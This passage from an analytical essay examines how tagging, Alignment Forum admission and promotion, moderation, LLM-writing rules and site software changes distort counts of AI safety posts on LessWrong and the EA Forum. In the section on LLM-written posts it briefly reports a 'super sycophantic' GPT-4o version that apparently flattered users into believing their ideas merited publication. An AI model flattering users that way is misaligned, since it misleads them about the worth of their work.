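The team was impressed by the tagger's accuracy but gave no error rate. An error rate is hard to measure because LessWrong doesn't record when someone considers a tag and decides against it. If a post has no tag, it may be off-topic, or nobody may have checked it. For the same reason, the team lacked good training data for most of its other tags. There is also no published error rate for human taggers, so the accuracy of automated and human tagging can't be compared.

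Error rates matter because mistakes affect growth as well as totals. Take another invented example. A tagger catches 90% of AI safety posts and wrongly tags 5% of the rest:

measured share = 0.90 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

If the true share of AI safety posts is 10%, the measured share is 13.5%. If the true share is 20%, the measured share is 22%. Both measurements are too high, but the measured share grows by only 63% when the true share doubles.

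Matt Brooks and Alejandro Botas looked beyond tags and analysed the text of the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. Brooks sorted the posts by similarity into anywhere from 2 to 60 groups, tracked keywords over time and had an LLM summarise each month up to August 2025. The summaries describe AI as dominating several months, but they are impressions and don't include AI's share of posts. Keywords can also mislead, because one person's many comments can skew them. In July 2025, "nematode", a kind of tiny worm, was a more popular keyword than "existential risk". One reader took this as confirmation of how much Vasco Grilo, who writes about the welfare of soil animals, likes the subject. Grilo wrote 1,134 comments in the period analysed.

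Botas had LLMs grade every fourth post for the quality of its reasoning, which might let an analyst count only serious posts about AI. The grades correlated with karma, and better models' grades correlated more strongly. But familiar authors and popular opinions also get more karma, and one reader thought the models might be responding to tone or complicated language. Another noticed that a news update with job listings had received a particularly high grade. Botas accepted that karma was a flawed standard and suggested having philosophers grade the same posts. Topic labels would be much easier to test, since two people could label a few hundred random posts as safety research or not, then compare their labels with each other's and with the software's.

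## The Alignment Forum as a selected part of LessWrong

An analyst who distrusts topic tags could count posts on the AI Alignment Forum instead. Researchers and moderators choose what appears there, so the count would leave out most of the chatbot tips and model news tagged AI on LessWrong. But the count would depend on how many people the administrators admit and how much outside work those people accept.

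### From the Agent Foundations Forum to the 2018 launch

The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site for highly technical discussion. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry says the older site began around 2015, while Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that MIRI had built and maintained it for the past two years. Agent foundations, the attempt to work out a basic theory of reasoning agents, is only one approach to alignment, and by 2018 the people running the site wanted researchers with different approaches to talk to each other. The site was also hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. After several months of discussion, the people running it agreed with the LessWrong team to build a replacement on LessWrong's code.

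The Alignment Forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018, and the finished site followed on 29 October. To fill the beta, the team copied over some LessWrong posts that seemed to fit and invited a few people to write new ones. So many posts appeared on one day that a reader asked whether they were imports or the forum's normal volume. They came from people attending a MIRI summer programme, who had spent the day writing up their ideas. The organisers hadn't expected so many to finish, since the previous year's attempt had produced about two posts.

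The new forum was meant to be a single online hub where researchers could discuss every idea in the field, and to give newcomers an easier way in. For the newcomers, the team arranged three introductory series, including one by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI and one compiled by Rohin Shah. The team planned to publish about one instalment a day for six to eight weeks, or roughly 40 to 55 posts in the forum's first two months, all commissioned before it opened.

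The team also asked people invited to the beta how much they expected to write. The 34 who answered predicted a combined 0.99 posts a day (about 360 a year) and 3.2 comments a day. So a few dozen people could have produced hundreds of posts a year without anyone new entering the field.

### How a text gets onto the forum

A member's post appears on both sites immediately. Outsiders can comment only on the LessWrong version, while members' comments on the Alignment Forum appear on both.

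A non-member has to post on LessWrong first. A member or moderator who thinks the post belongs on the Alignment Forum can promote it, so that it appears on both sites. Members who aren't sure can press a button to suggest the post instead. The author keeps control of a promoted post and can answer members' comments on it. Members and moderators can promote comments in the same way, without the rest of the thread.

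New members join by invitation from the administrators. One way to become a candidate, according to Habryka, is through the software, which recommends people to the moderators if members often promote their writing and give it a lot of karma. There is also an application form, but the team uses it to collect information for its next round of invitations and doesn't reply to applications. A moderator explained in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum* that they would mostly read a candidate's comments on Alignment Forum posts and consider whether they would reliably promote comments like those, but found it harder to say what makes a comment good.

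Members' votes count towards a separate Alignment Forum karma score. Members can also promote anyone else's work, which is why the team thinks of them as curators more than authors. Most people with posts on the forum aren't members, so a list of its authors doesn't reliably show who its members are.

In practice, a few members do almost all the promoting. One member had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post, and was surprised to hear the team describe members as curators. A LessWrong user with some promoted posts and comments called the selection haphazard and said that anyone who read only their Alignment Forum profile would get the wrong idea of their work. The user therefore asked for an explanation, more control, or the removal of all their posts and comments from the Alignment Forum.

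### Double counting

The team made the Alignment Forum part of LessWrong partly because earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular visitors, and many of the researchers they wanted were already reading LessWrong. Sharing code and moderators between the two sites also saved work.

Adding the two sites' totals counts shared posts twice. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues downloaded 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and about 28,250 LessWrong posts in March 2022, leaving out event announcements. If the LessWrong download included every Alignment Forum post, the sum would be about 7.6% too high. The error is larger for AI posts alone. If 30% of the LessWrong posts were about AI and these included everything on the Alignment Forum, the sum would be about 25% too high.

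Charting the two sites separately avoids double counting, but people may still read two rising lines as two independent signs of growth. Each additional Alignment Forum post also adds one to LessWrong's total. If the number of Alignment Forum posts and the number of posts found only on LessWrong varied independently and by equal amounts, the Alignment Forum's count would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with LessWrong's total, because it is part of that total. The correlation would be weaker, but still positive, if the Alignment Forum's count varied less, as is likely for the smaller site. It is fairer to compare the Alignment Forum's posts with the LessWrong posts that never reached it.

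Even then, the two groups aren't fully independent, because promotion moves posts from one to the other. If moderators promoted twice as many posts next year while people wrote as much as before, the Alignment Forum would appear to grow and the rest of LessWrong to shrink.

### Admission and promotion as part of the count

The number of posts on the Alignment Forum in a year has two parts:

forum posts = members × posts per member + non-members' alignment posts × share promoted

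Only some of these terms have much to do with the size of the field. Administrators set the number of members, and the share promoted depends on how strict the promoters are and how much time they have. The table gives an invented example.

| Invented example | Members | Posts per member | Non-members' alignment posts | Share promoted | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 5 | 500 | 20% | 500 |
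| Year 2 | 80 | 5 | 1,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Year 3 | 80 | 5 | 1,000 | 30% | 700 |

In year 2, non-members write twice as many alignment posts, but the promoters promote the same number as before, so the forum's count stays flat. In year 3, nobody writes more, but the promoters promote a larger share of the posts, and the count rises by 40%.

The Alignment Forum may have had a period like year 2. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, the moderator also described a "transition period" in which no one had been paying active attention to promoting posts and comments or adding members. New researchers who began writing on LessWrong during that time would have been less likely to appear in the Alignment Forum's count than those who started earlier, regardless of the quality of their work.

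The forum's team never planned for membership to grow with the field. At launch it put membership at 50 to 100 people and said this would grow rarely and slowly. It also thought that 50 to 100 people worked in the field, so the forum could plausibly have admitted most of them in 2018. If the field then grew several times over while membership grew only a little, the forum would have covered a smaller share of the field each year.

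### The 2021 dispute over membership

In 2021 a PhD student working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, published a complaint on LessWrong about the Alignment Forum's membership process. The student had applied through the website in 2020 and again some months later, and had never received a reply. During this time the student and an existing member were writing a review of interpretability research that summarized 70 papers. When the co-author asked a moderator about the applications, the moderator suggested posting the review on LessWrong, from where it could be promoted to the Alignment Forum. The pair saw no point in this, since the co-author could post it on the Alignment Forum directly.

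They published the review that April. The student was listed as an author but couldn't reply to comments on the Alignment Forum, so the co-author answered them. Afterwards, a moderator told the pair that the student still wouldn't become a member, and that nobody was currently responsible for adding members.

The student concluded that the forum had in effect been closed to the public for more than six months. At the time, most AI researchers regarded long-term AI safety as a fringe concern, so candidates for university jobs avoided mentioning it in their talks. The student worried that academics who heard they couldn't post on the field's main forum might take the field even less seriously. Posting on LessWrong instead seemed odd to the student, who thought of it as a site about rationality and hadn't wanted the review to appear only there. The student also worried that people would associate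 AI safety with political arguments involving LessWrong.

The manager of the team that runs both sites apologised for the confusion and agreed that the process was unclear. One cause was a bug that prevented a post's co-authors from replying to comments, though its main author could. But the manager defended the high bar for membership. Before the launch, almost every researcher the team consulted had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because the discussion on most open forums was so poor. A queue for submissions, with feedback on each one, would have needed two or three full-time moderators. The manager also thought that posting on LessWrong and asking for promotion was easier than getting into a journal. Only one or two people a month asked for promotion, and the team could have handled ten times as many.

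The student disagreed about journals, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. Another researcher said the forum had made alignment research much easier for outsiders to read than most academic discussion, but that academics wouldn't see it as easier to write for, since anyone can submit a paper to a conference. Someone who had helped design the system said it clearly wasn't working. The designers had kept standards high, which made the standards hard to explain, and had hoped membership wouldn't matter much because non-members would be happy to post on LessWrong.

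The manager then told the student that the team had considered their record and decided it wasn't good enough, at least without more relevant papers or very strong references. But the manager suspected the team had a blind spot about research on transparency, another name for interpretability. Computer science journals already accepted such work, so much of it had appeared where the team didn't see it. The manager thought the policy might well change and the team might later feel silly about the decision.

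If moderators know one kind of research better than another, the forum's total will follow the kind they know, which matters more for the count than the unanswered applications. Kirchner and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this: theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, and applied work tended to appear as preprints, papers put online before or instead of formal publication. Theorists also had fewer places to publish, which could explain the pattern without any selection by moderators. Either way, a shift in the field from theory to experiments would slow the growth of the forum's count even if the total amount of research kept rising.

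The manager ended by outlining a new system in which an administrator would review submissions within three working days, but warned that the team might drop it if it took too much work. If a change like that lasted, more posts from people like the student could reach the forum, and an analyst who didn't know about it might mistake the increase for growth in interpretability research.

### A hub, but not for everything

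An Alignment Forum count would measure the field better if the forum held nearly all of the field's discussion. At launch, the team wanted a single hub for all the field's ideas, and Habryka described replacing the old site as an effort to centralise technical discussion.

Once the field had become much larger, however, a member of the team wrote that the Alignment Forum was "never intended as the central place for all AI Alignment discussion". The aim, by this account, had been to have any public place for it, at a time when basically everyone in the field had read Yudkowsky's Sequences. The team member now wished that alignment researchers had another forum to go to, which would leave LessWrong freer to shape its own culture, and said the team might rename the Alignment Forum, start a broader one, or close it and let others fill the gap. Lightcone Infrastructure still listed the forum among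 its projects in December 2025.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the later one may partly be a reinterpretation. It still matters because it describes how the people who control admission came to see the site. Operators who don't want the forum to hold everything have little reason to expand it as the field grows.

### The yearly figures and the false start in 2018

Kirchner and colleagues published the only yearly series, which covers articles on the Alignment Forum and a major preprint server. They reported a rise from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, and noted in a footnote that the forum only opened in 2018.

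Researchers were already writing about alignment in 2017 on LessWrong, the Agent Foundations Forum, Paul Christiano's blog and the websites of AI laboratories, so the low starting figure can't mean that almost nobody was working on it. The new forum gave them a common venue, and some of the jump in its count came from people changing where they posted. Habryka said the team imported everything from the Agent Foundations Forum, so that site's older posts should be in the new archive, but a 2017 post on a personal blog would still be missing.

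The reported rise is also difficult to reconcile with the number of posts collected. If the forum's archive contained 20 posts for each of the ten years up to 2017, or 200 in all, the other 1,938 of the 2,138 posts would date from January 2018 to 21 March 2022, an average of about 460 a year. If "over 400" means a little over 400, the count must have jumped to about its final level when the forum opened and then stayed there. If the count grew steadily after 2018, the final figure must have been well above 400, or there were more early posts than the text suggests. The 2022 figure can't be a full year's total, since the data stop in March.

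People have nevertheless quoted the series as a measure of the field. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer interested in AI safety, cited the rise from under 20 to over 400 and added that Alignment Forum posts had grown much faster than preprints. The paper's initial data do show this, but the researchers suspected that their preprint collection, built on a list from 2020, was missing recent work. They trained a classifier to find more alignment papers, and with those included, preprints rose about as fast as Alignment Forum posts.

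Nobody seems to have published yearly counts of the forum's posts after March 2022, or yearly counts of its comments or members for any period. The only membership figure is the estimate of 50 to 100 from the launch. Anyone could produce newer post counts, because LessWrong marks posts that are also on the Alignment Forum, and the public *AI Alignment Research Dataset* collects the forum's posts as a separate source. But a download made today would show only which posts are on the forum now. To measure how promotion has changed, an analyst would also need the date each post reached the forum, which can be later than the date it was written.

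## Moderation and software changes that alter the counts

Moderators and automatic filters turn away some of what people send to a forum, so a count of published posts depends on them as well as on the writers. For any period:

published posts = submissions × acceptance rate

The table gives an invented example.

| Invented example | Submissions | Acceptance rate | Published posts |
|---|---|---|---|
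| Year 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Year 2 | 3,000 | 17% | 510 |

Submissions triple, but moderators accept a much smaller share of them, so the number of published posts rises by only 2%. Someone who counted published posts would conclude that almost nothing had happened. Submission counts could mislead too, because a chatbot can write an essay in a minute, and 2,000 extra submissions may not come from 2,000 people who care about the subject.

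The acceptance rate for newcomers can also be much lower than the overall rate. On LessWrong, most established users are "approved", which means their posts go live without review. If approved users wrote 400 of the 500 posts in year 1, then newcomers sent the other 600 submissions and 100 got through, an acceptance rate of 17%.

### LessWrong's filter for newcomers

Until 2023, LessWrong's moderators often let a new user's weak first post appear and downvoted it. On 4 April 2023, they announced stricter standards in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, because many people who had joined in the previous few months seemed more interested in discussing AI than in the site's standards of argument. Within days, new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and users would need a minimum karma, somewhere between 1 and 10, to vote.

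The moderators held newcomers' posts about AI to a higher standard than most others because there were so many of them. One moderator recommended that people who fell short spend about 16 hours reading background material and about four hours thinking about a single sub-question, then write up the result. The moderators therefore probably accepted a smaller share of newcomers' posts about AI than of newcomers' posts on other topics, just when interest in AI was rising fastest. They also scrutinized some other kinds of first post more closely, including fiction, long manifestos and requests for help with depression.

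Later that month, a moderator wrote that the right standard depended on how many new people were arriving. If ten times as many came, the team might have to reject more good posts by mistake to keep bad ones from swamping the site. Under this rule, the acceptance rate falls as submissions rise, so a surge of interest will look smaller in the number of published posts than it was.

By early May, a team member was reviewing every new user's first post or comment, and rejected ones were going on a public page, usually with a reason, according to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*. The team stopped approving weak posts and then downvoting them partly because those posts still appeared in search results and in the list of all posts. An essay that would have been counted in 2022 might therefore not have been counted in mid-2023. The change matters less for charts like Raemon's tally of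 October 2022, which left out posts with negative karma and so would have excluded many of the posts that moderators now reject.

Some writers whose posts were rejected followed the moderators' suggestion and moved their questions to open threads about AI, so beginners' questions that would once have been posts became comments.

An analyst can estimate the acceptance rate by comparing the public list of rejected posts with published ones. The estimate would leave out ordinary spam, which moderators handle separately, and people who read the warnings and never submitted anything. It would also include odd material, such as the article in Chinese, the video message to Yudkowsky, and the large amount of fiction and basic questions that one reader found in the list in 2023. The standard rejection reasons also indicate what the team turns away. One rejected post still carries a notice that LessWrong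 gets "lots of AI essays/papers every day" and can't review them all thoroughly, and a second notice that a language model might have written the text.

Moderators also sometimes ban established users or limit how often they can post or comment. LessWrong's list of moderation posts includes "What's with all the bans recently?" from April 2024. Restricting a few of the busiest accounts can noticeably lower the totals.

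### Posts written by language models

In March 2025 LessWrong adopted a policy on LLM writing because it was receiving more and more posts and comments that seemed to come from a model. Writers who used AI for help had to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, check and vouch for everything in the text, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could include unedited AI text if they labelled it and put it in a collapsible section. First-time writers couldn't use any AI text.

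The rules' effect depended on how well moderators could recognise AI text. In the comments, an apparent moderator was confident that many new submissions came from AI, but said that distinguishing them from human writing had become much harder in the previous month or two and might become impossible within months. The published count includes any AI-written post that moderators miss.

In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that the amount of new content posted to LessWrong had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the AI policy. This figure must include submissions that moderators later removed, so it doesn't mean that three times as many posts appeared. The team cut the time it spent processing submissions by about 40% by building software to detect AI text and redesigning the moderators' screen. On that estimate, three times as many submissions would still take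 moderators 1.8 times as long to process.

The appeal also had a chart of rejected posts per month, with a jump in March 2025. Lightcone attributed the jump to a "super sycophantic" version of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. This is plausible, since a chatbot that flatters its users may convince more of them that their ideas deserve an audience. But the new LLM policy came out in the same month, and rejections depend on both terms:

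rejected posts = submissions × (1 − acceptance rate)

At a constant 1,000 submissions a month, lowering the acceptance rate from 50% to 40% would raise rejections from 500 to 600. Weekly figures for submissions and rejections would help distinguish a lower acceptance rate from a rise in submissions.

The number of published posts changed much less. A user counted 507 in February 2026, compared with 477 in the month before the Inkhaven residency, presumably October 2025. That is a rise of 6%, or 18% in posts per day, because February is shorter. This comparison starts too late to cover the whole surge, but it shows no sign of a tripling.

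In March 2026 the moderators replaced the policy on LLM writing. They admitted that the old rules had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. Under the new rules, text that an LLM has written or heavily edited must go in a marked block that names the model. Authors can still use LLMs for research and light editing without a block. The team also extended automatic rejection to approved users' posts that score too high on its AI detector, and it lowered the score that triggers rejection. The detector ignores text inside the blocks.

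These changes could raise or lower the published total. The blocks allow some posts that the old rules forbade, while the detector removes some that used to go straight onto the site. Approved users write many of the site's posts, so a chart that spans March 2026 compares counts made under two different filters. However, the page's code records the model's name in each block, so analysts can now measure how much of the site's text authors say came from an LLM.

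### Objections to the 2026 rules

Several established writers worried that the rules would apply to the way they normally write. One dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose in the writer's own style, and edits the result. Read strictly, the rules would have required this writer to put several popular posts entirely in LLM blocks. A moderator replied that light editing after transcription was fine, and another said the detector wouldn't have flagged any of those posts. A second writer, two-thirds of the way through a long series made in much the same way, at first said the rule would make them very sad. Later they decided that the cleaned-up transcripts were "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand.

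Another suggestion was to label each post with how much an LLM had contributed. A moderator answered that this would defeat the purpose of the rules. Posts on LessWrong are supposed to be testimony about what their authors believe and experienced. If a post were labeled half AI-written, readers wouldn't know which half to treat as testimony.

In an essay against the policy, one user doubted that detectors were good enough, citing a 2025 study in which GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave human-written essays of 350 to 800 words an average 14.75% chance of being AI-written. That average doesn't give the share of human essays a filter would reject, which depends on how the scores vary and where the moderators set the limit. But the lower limit adopted in 2026 will catch at least as many human-written posts as the old one, and probably more.

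The essay also argued that scrupulous people would stop using LLMs and write more slowly, while others would ignore the rule and account for a growing share of posts. A moderator called the argument confused because the new policy was almost strictly more permissive than the old one. That was true of the written rules, but the old ones had hardly restrained established users, and the team was now promising to enforce the new ones more strictly. The number of published posts depends on enforcement, so the moderator's reply does not answer the argument as it applies to established users.

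The objection most relevant to measuring research came from a user who thought the blocks would stigmatise attempts to automate alignment research and drive them to other sites. Someone might spend weeks guiding an AI agent to a good result, the user argued, only for readers to skip it along with the worst LLM essays. A moderator replied that people could use LLMs for research as long as they wrote the text themselves, and that current models couldn't yet do useful alignment research with little human help. The moderator thought there was an over 80% chance that, once models could, such research would come from AI laboratories first. Both sides agreed that writing produced mostly by AI will fare worse on LessWrong. If AI systems write up a growing share of research, the site's post count will increasingly understate how much research is being done.

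One moderator wanted to go further. They thought it was a mistake for more than 75% of LessWrong users to give LLMs a significant part in their writing, and they had seen obviously LLM-written posts reach about 20 karma. Counting only posts above 20 karma may therefore not exclude such posts.

### What the EA Forum changed

Moderators on the EA Forum check each new user's first post or comment, according to an older guide on the site. The forum has no public page of rejected posts, but Sarah Cheng, who ran CEA's online team until 2026, wrote that she was convinced it should add one like LessWrong's. She expected this to reduce the number of people posting in the short term and wasn't sure about the long term, but she preferred a smaller, healthier forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet.

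LessWrong's team argued that its page should make newcomers less afraid to post, because rejection by a few moderators would spare them many public downvotes. One newcomer agreed, having found the downvotes on their first posts jarring. The two predictions could both be right if more people submit posts and moderators accept fewer of them.

The EA Forum made its largest layout change in early 2023, after the FTX collapse. Its team believed the voting system was drawing more attention to posts about the movement itself than users wanted. As a test, the Forum moved those posts from the top of the frontpage to a separate section further down, which showed only three at a time, and removed their comments from the list of recent discussion. Only moderators and their helpers could apply the Community tag that marked these posts, in case authors tried to avoid it.

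Soon afterwards a reader wrote that engagement with community posts had clearly fallen, and asked whether other posts had gained. Comments across the whole Forum fell in the same months. Arguments about FTX were also dying down, so that and the new layout probably both contributed, and a chart of total comments can't separate their effects. Posts about AI safety also had less competition at the top of the page, which may have brought them more votes and comments even if no more people were interested in AI.

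In the same update, the team closed its subforums, which were small discussion areas on topics such as bioethics and forecasting. This probably had little effect on the totals, since hardly anyone had used them and most of their content also appeared on the frontpage. The team estimated that the Forum had a little under 10,000 monthly users, of whom 1,000 to 3,000 posted or commented. The update also let authors tag quick takes by topic, so a count of AI safety quick takes by tag can't go back much further than 2023.

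The EA Forum's moderators have dealt with poor LLM writing case by case, sometimes by moving a post off the frontpage. The Forum also had a policy of asking authors to disclose their use of LLMs, which it replaced with automatic labels in July 2026. Moved and labelled posts still count toward the Forum's total, while posts rejected on LessWrong are removed from its total, so the same number of LLM essays would raise the EA Forum's count more than LessWrong's.

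On 29 June 2026 CEA announced that it had moved the Forum's first pages, including the home page and the post page, to its new codebase. These pages accounted for just over 80% of the Forum's traffic. CEA expected moving the rest to take another 12 to 18 months, with less than one full-time engineer working on the Forum.

Users soon reported faults that could affect the counts. One user couldn't crosspost to LessWrong because the login button returned an error. An LLM the user asked to investigate traced the error to requests going to the new site, which didn't yet handle them. If others had the same problem, some posts that summer may have appeared on only one forum instead of both. Another user could no longer remove tags from their own posts. A third lost the settings that showed them less of certain topics, and a fourth saw a front page full of posts with around zero karma, a problem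 CEA fixed. Each fault is small, but a dip in crossposts or comments in July 2026 could come from the move.

### Relaunches, votes and feeds

A reader of Achmiz's 2018 charts of LessWrong activity was surprised to see so little change at the site's 2017 relaunch. A member of the LessWrong team replied that the relaunch showed up fairly clearly in several of the team's own measures, but agreed that its effect on the number of comments was relatively minor. The team's chart of votes had a dramatic spike, but this came from importing data, so it isn't evidence of enthusiasm.

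The heavier votes in LessWrong's new voting system had a larger effect on karma. For example, a post upvoted by 20 readers gets 20 karma if each vote is worth one point. If ten of those votes are worth two points instead, the post gets 30 karma, 50% more with no new readers.

Weighted votes can also keep raising karma after the switch, because users who gain enough karma cast heavier votes, which give other users more karma. Average karma can therefore rise for years while the number of voters stays the same. An analyst can avoid this by downloading the individual anonymised votes and counting the upvotes, although the team member warned that this would be "a bit of a pain". The minimum karma for voting, introduced in 2023, also affects the number of votes because it excludes some of the newest users.

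Quick takes tend to have low scores, with many staying between one and four points. In 2023 a moderator considered starting each quick take with its author's strong vote, as posts already did, to make the interesting ones easier to find. This would have raised their karma without any reader voting. Moderators also discussed sending weaker newcomers to write quick takes instead of posts, but another member of the team opposed it. Either decision would have changed the number of posts or quick takes without changing how much people wanted to write.

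LessWrong has changed the posts it shows readers several times, and this can affect what they vote and comment on. In January 2023 it began to promote posts on rationality and world modelling in its list of latest posts, which gave them an advantage over AI posts. If these posts got more votes and comments as a result, AI's share of the site's karma and comments would have fallen without any loss of interest in AI. At another time, a moderator temporarily put AI policy posts on the frontpage that wouldn't normally have qualified, because there was so much important policy discussion. That would have raised AI's share.

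In 2025 LessWrong added a frontpage feed that mixes new posts and comments with older ones and tries to match each reader's interests. Lightcone Infrastructure said a simple list of recent comments no longer worked because people were writing so much. Habryka was dissatisfied with the feed because it showed him too many old posts and too little recent discussion. The feed will probably bring old posts more comments and votes, which makes it more important to date comments by when people wrote them.

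### Staff time and engagement

CEA's online team had little success increasing engagement with the EA Forum. Usage stopped declining in 2025, the same year the Forum's staff fell from about five full-time positions to about two. At 240 engagement hours a day, that is 48 hours per position with five staff and 120 with two.

Cheng counted this as an achievement, but she was surprised by how little the technical work affected engagement. For example, the team had been certain it would help to adjust how quickly each user's frontpage changed based on how often they visited. She thought the Forum needed a steadier supply of good posts, mainly from a small group of strong contributors.

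The staff cut is only weak evidence that the team made no difference. The decline after the FTX controversies may have been ending anyway, and managers usually cut the least useful work first. Some damage could take longer than a year to appear. Still, if the work of five people couldn't reverse the decline and the loss of three didn't restart it, the main causes of the rises and falls in the Forum's activity were probably outside the team's control. Changes to layout and acceptance rules, by contrast, can alter what a chart counts within a day, and most take little staff time.

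### Changes to mark on a chart

| Date | Site | Change | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | LessWrong | Relaunch on new software | Small rise in comments; a spike in votes from imported data |
| By November 2018 | LessWrong | New vote weights | Higher karma for the same number of votes |
| 7 November 2018 | EA Forum | Relaunch on LessWrong's software | New vote weights and frontpage ranking |
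| January 2023 | LessWrong | Automatic tagging; promotion of rationality and world modelling posts | Changes in the number of AI posts and their share of votes |
| Early 2023 | EA Forum | Separate section for community posts; end of subforums | Fewer comments on community posts |
| 4 April 2023 | LessWrong | Stricter standards for newcomers; minimum karma for voting | Fewer new users' posts, comments and votes |
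| By early May 2023 | LessWrong | Public list of rejected posts | First chance to estimate the acceptance rate |
| March 2025 | LessWrong | Policy on LLM writing | More rejected posts |
| 2025 | LessWrong | New frontpage feed | More activity on old posts |
| March 2026 | LessWrong | LLM blocks; automatic rejection extended to approved users | A new filter on established writers |
| 29 June 2026 | EA Forum | First pages on the new codebase | Broken crossposting and lost topic settings |
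| July 2026 | EA Forum | Automatic labels for LLM writing | Labelled posts still in the total |

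## News, controversy and the rises and falls since 2017

CEA's staff found that their technical work had little effect on engagement on the EA Forum, which suggests that most of the large rises and falls have causes outside the forums. Operators and users usually attribute these changes to news, scandals or a few famous essays. Most of these explanations are plausible, but few people have checked them against the dates or activity on another site.

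### The figures from 2017 to 2026

| Period | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Recovery from the low point of 2016–17 | Growth |
| 2022 | Steep rise in AI posts from April | Rapid growth, then a peak around the FTX collapse in November |
| 2023 | Peak on many measures | Fall in posts and a larger fall in comments |
| 2024 | Lower than 2023 on those measures | Decline all year; 11,318 people logged in |
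| 2025 | About a third more visits than in 2024, after a correction for AI agents | Stable; 11,419 people logged in |
| 2026 | 507 posts in February | No usage figures from CEA, it seems |

In late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that LessWrong's activity had grown by around four to five times since 2017 on almost all measures. If that means four to five times the 2017 level, activity grew 22% to 26% a year. But the site was nearly inactive in 2017, so measuring from that year makes its growth look stronger. Activity had only about doubled since the old site's peak in 2011–13, or grown roughly 6% a year from 2012 to 2024.

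Lightcone also estimated that users had added about 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments since 2017. That is around 360 posts a month over seven years. The latest public figure seems to be a user's count of 507 posts in February 2026, about 40% above that average.

The increase for 2025 is less certain. With Lightcone Infrastructure's suggested correction for AI agents, there were about 50% more users than in 2024 and a third more sessions and views.

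The best recent figures for the EA Forum come from CEA's February 2026 report on all its programmes. The number of people who logged in during the year rose by 1% between 2024 and 2025, while the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote at least one post or comment fell from 1,809 to 1,798. Commenters on the report pointed out that CEA's public dashboard stopped at February 2025, and a staff member replied that other projects had taken priority over maintaining it. Sarah Cheng's farewell post of 27 July 2026, *Moving on from the EA Forum*, gave no usage figures for 2026.

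### The spring of 2022

In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, Raemon gave several reasons for the rise in AI posts that began in April 2022. That month Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity", an essay written partly as an April Fools' joke, in which he announced that MIRI no longer expected humanity to survive advanced AI. In June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons for expecting that outcome. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 also came out in April. Raemon had the impression that these events first convinced many people that the danger was real, and that they wrote posts as they worked out what to think. At the same time, training programmes such as SERI MATS and Refine were starting to bring people into full-time safety work.

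"Death With Dignity", PaLM and DALL-E 2 all appeared within about a week, so their effects are indistinguishable in Raemon's monthly totals. "AGI Ruin" came too late to start the rise, though it could have prolonged it. The training programmes are a better explanation for the later months than for April. They bring people in in groups, and participants need time to produce something worth posting, so the effect should be a gradual or stepped increase.

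Posts under the other core tags stayed about level, so a general cause, such as a software change or an influx of readers of all kinds, is unlikely. This doesn't show whether the essays or the models caused the rise, because both would have raised only AI posts.

Raemon's list omits funding. That October, one commenter noted that Open Philanthropy and FTX were offering very large sums for alignment work and largely couldn't find enough places to put them. Such funding can pay for both researchers and their posts, so part of the rise may have been field growth that depended on FTX, which was about to go bankrupt.

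The rising number of AI posts also put some readers off. One commenter read almost none of them because there were so many, and visited the site less often as a result. Another, who found talk of AI doom frightening, had hidden the AI tag and was close to blocking LessWrong.

### Hacker News as a comparison

AI attracted more attention almost everywhere in these years, so a rise on LessWrong is weak evidence about AI safety unless it differs from the rise elsewhere. Hacker News, a site for programmers and startup founders, offers a rough comparison. Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the firm Fractal, counted the AI stories among the 24,910 that reached its top ten between January 2019 and 15 August 2025. He found 39 in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022 and 174 in the first quarter of 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In*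 (2025).

The 24,910 stories amount to about ten a day. On that basis, AI's share of the top ten was about 4% at the start of 2019, 9% at the end of 2022 and 19% three months later.

Gizmodo reports 337 AI stories for the third quarter of 2025 by 15 August, when the quarter was only half over. If that count is right, AI made up about 71% of the top stories in those weeks, up from at most 36% in the previous quarter, which had fewer than 337 AI stories over twice as many days. A jump that large is possible but suspicious. The 337 may be a projection for the full quarter, which would put the share at about 36%. AI stories were therefore about nine times as frequent as in early 2019 if the figure is a projection, or about 17 times as frequent if it is a half-quarter count.

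The number of AI stories on Hacker News doubled just after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but AI posts on LessWrong had started to rise seven months earlier. The Hacker News count grew only from 39 to 89 over nearly four years up to the end of 2022, so general interest in AI probably wasn't the main reason for LessWrong's rise that spring. Something closer to LessWrong seems to have mattered more, although its readers may just have taken PaLM and DALL-E 2 more seriously than programmers did.

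Perkel's count measures AI's share of attention, because a top ten always has ten places, whereas the number of LessWrong posts has no fixed limit. Perkel also classed 27% of the AI stories as negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the third. Many of the people who pushed AI stories up the page that summer may have been tired of AI.

### ChatGPT and the 2023 peak

LessWrong's 2023 spike was over by late 2024, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Of the three causes it gave, ChatGPT has the strongest evidence, since activity also rose at the right time on Hacker News, which had little connection with Yudkowsky. "List of Lethalities" came out half a year before 2023 began. It could have raised the 2023 totals if it brought in people who stayed, as John Wentworth thought "Death With Dignity" had done, but a burst of reaction to it would have ended before 2023.

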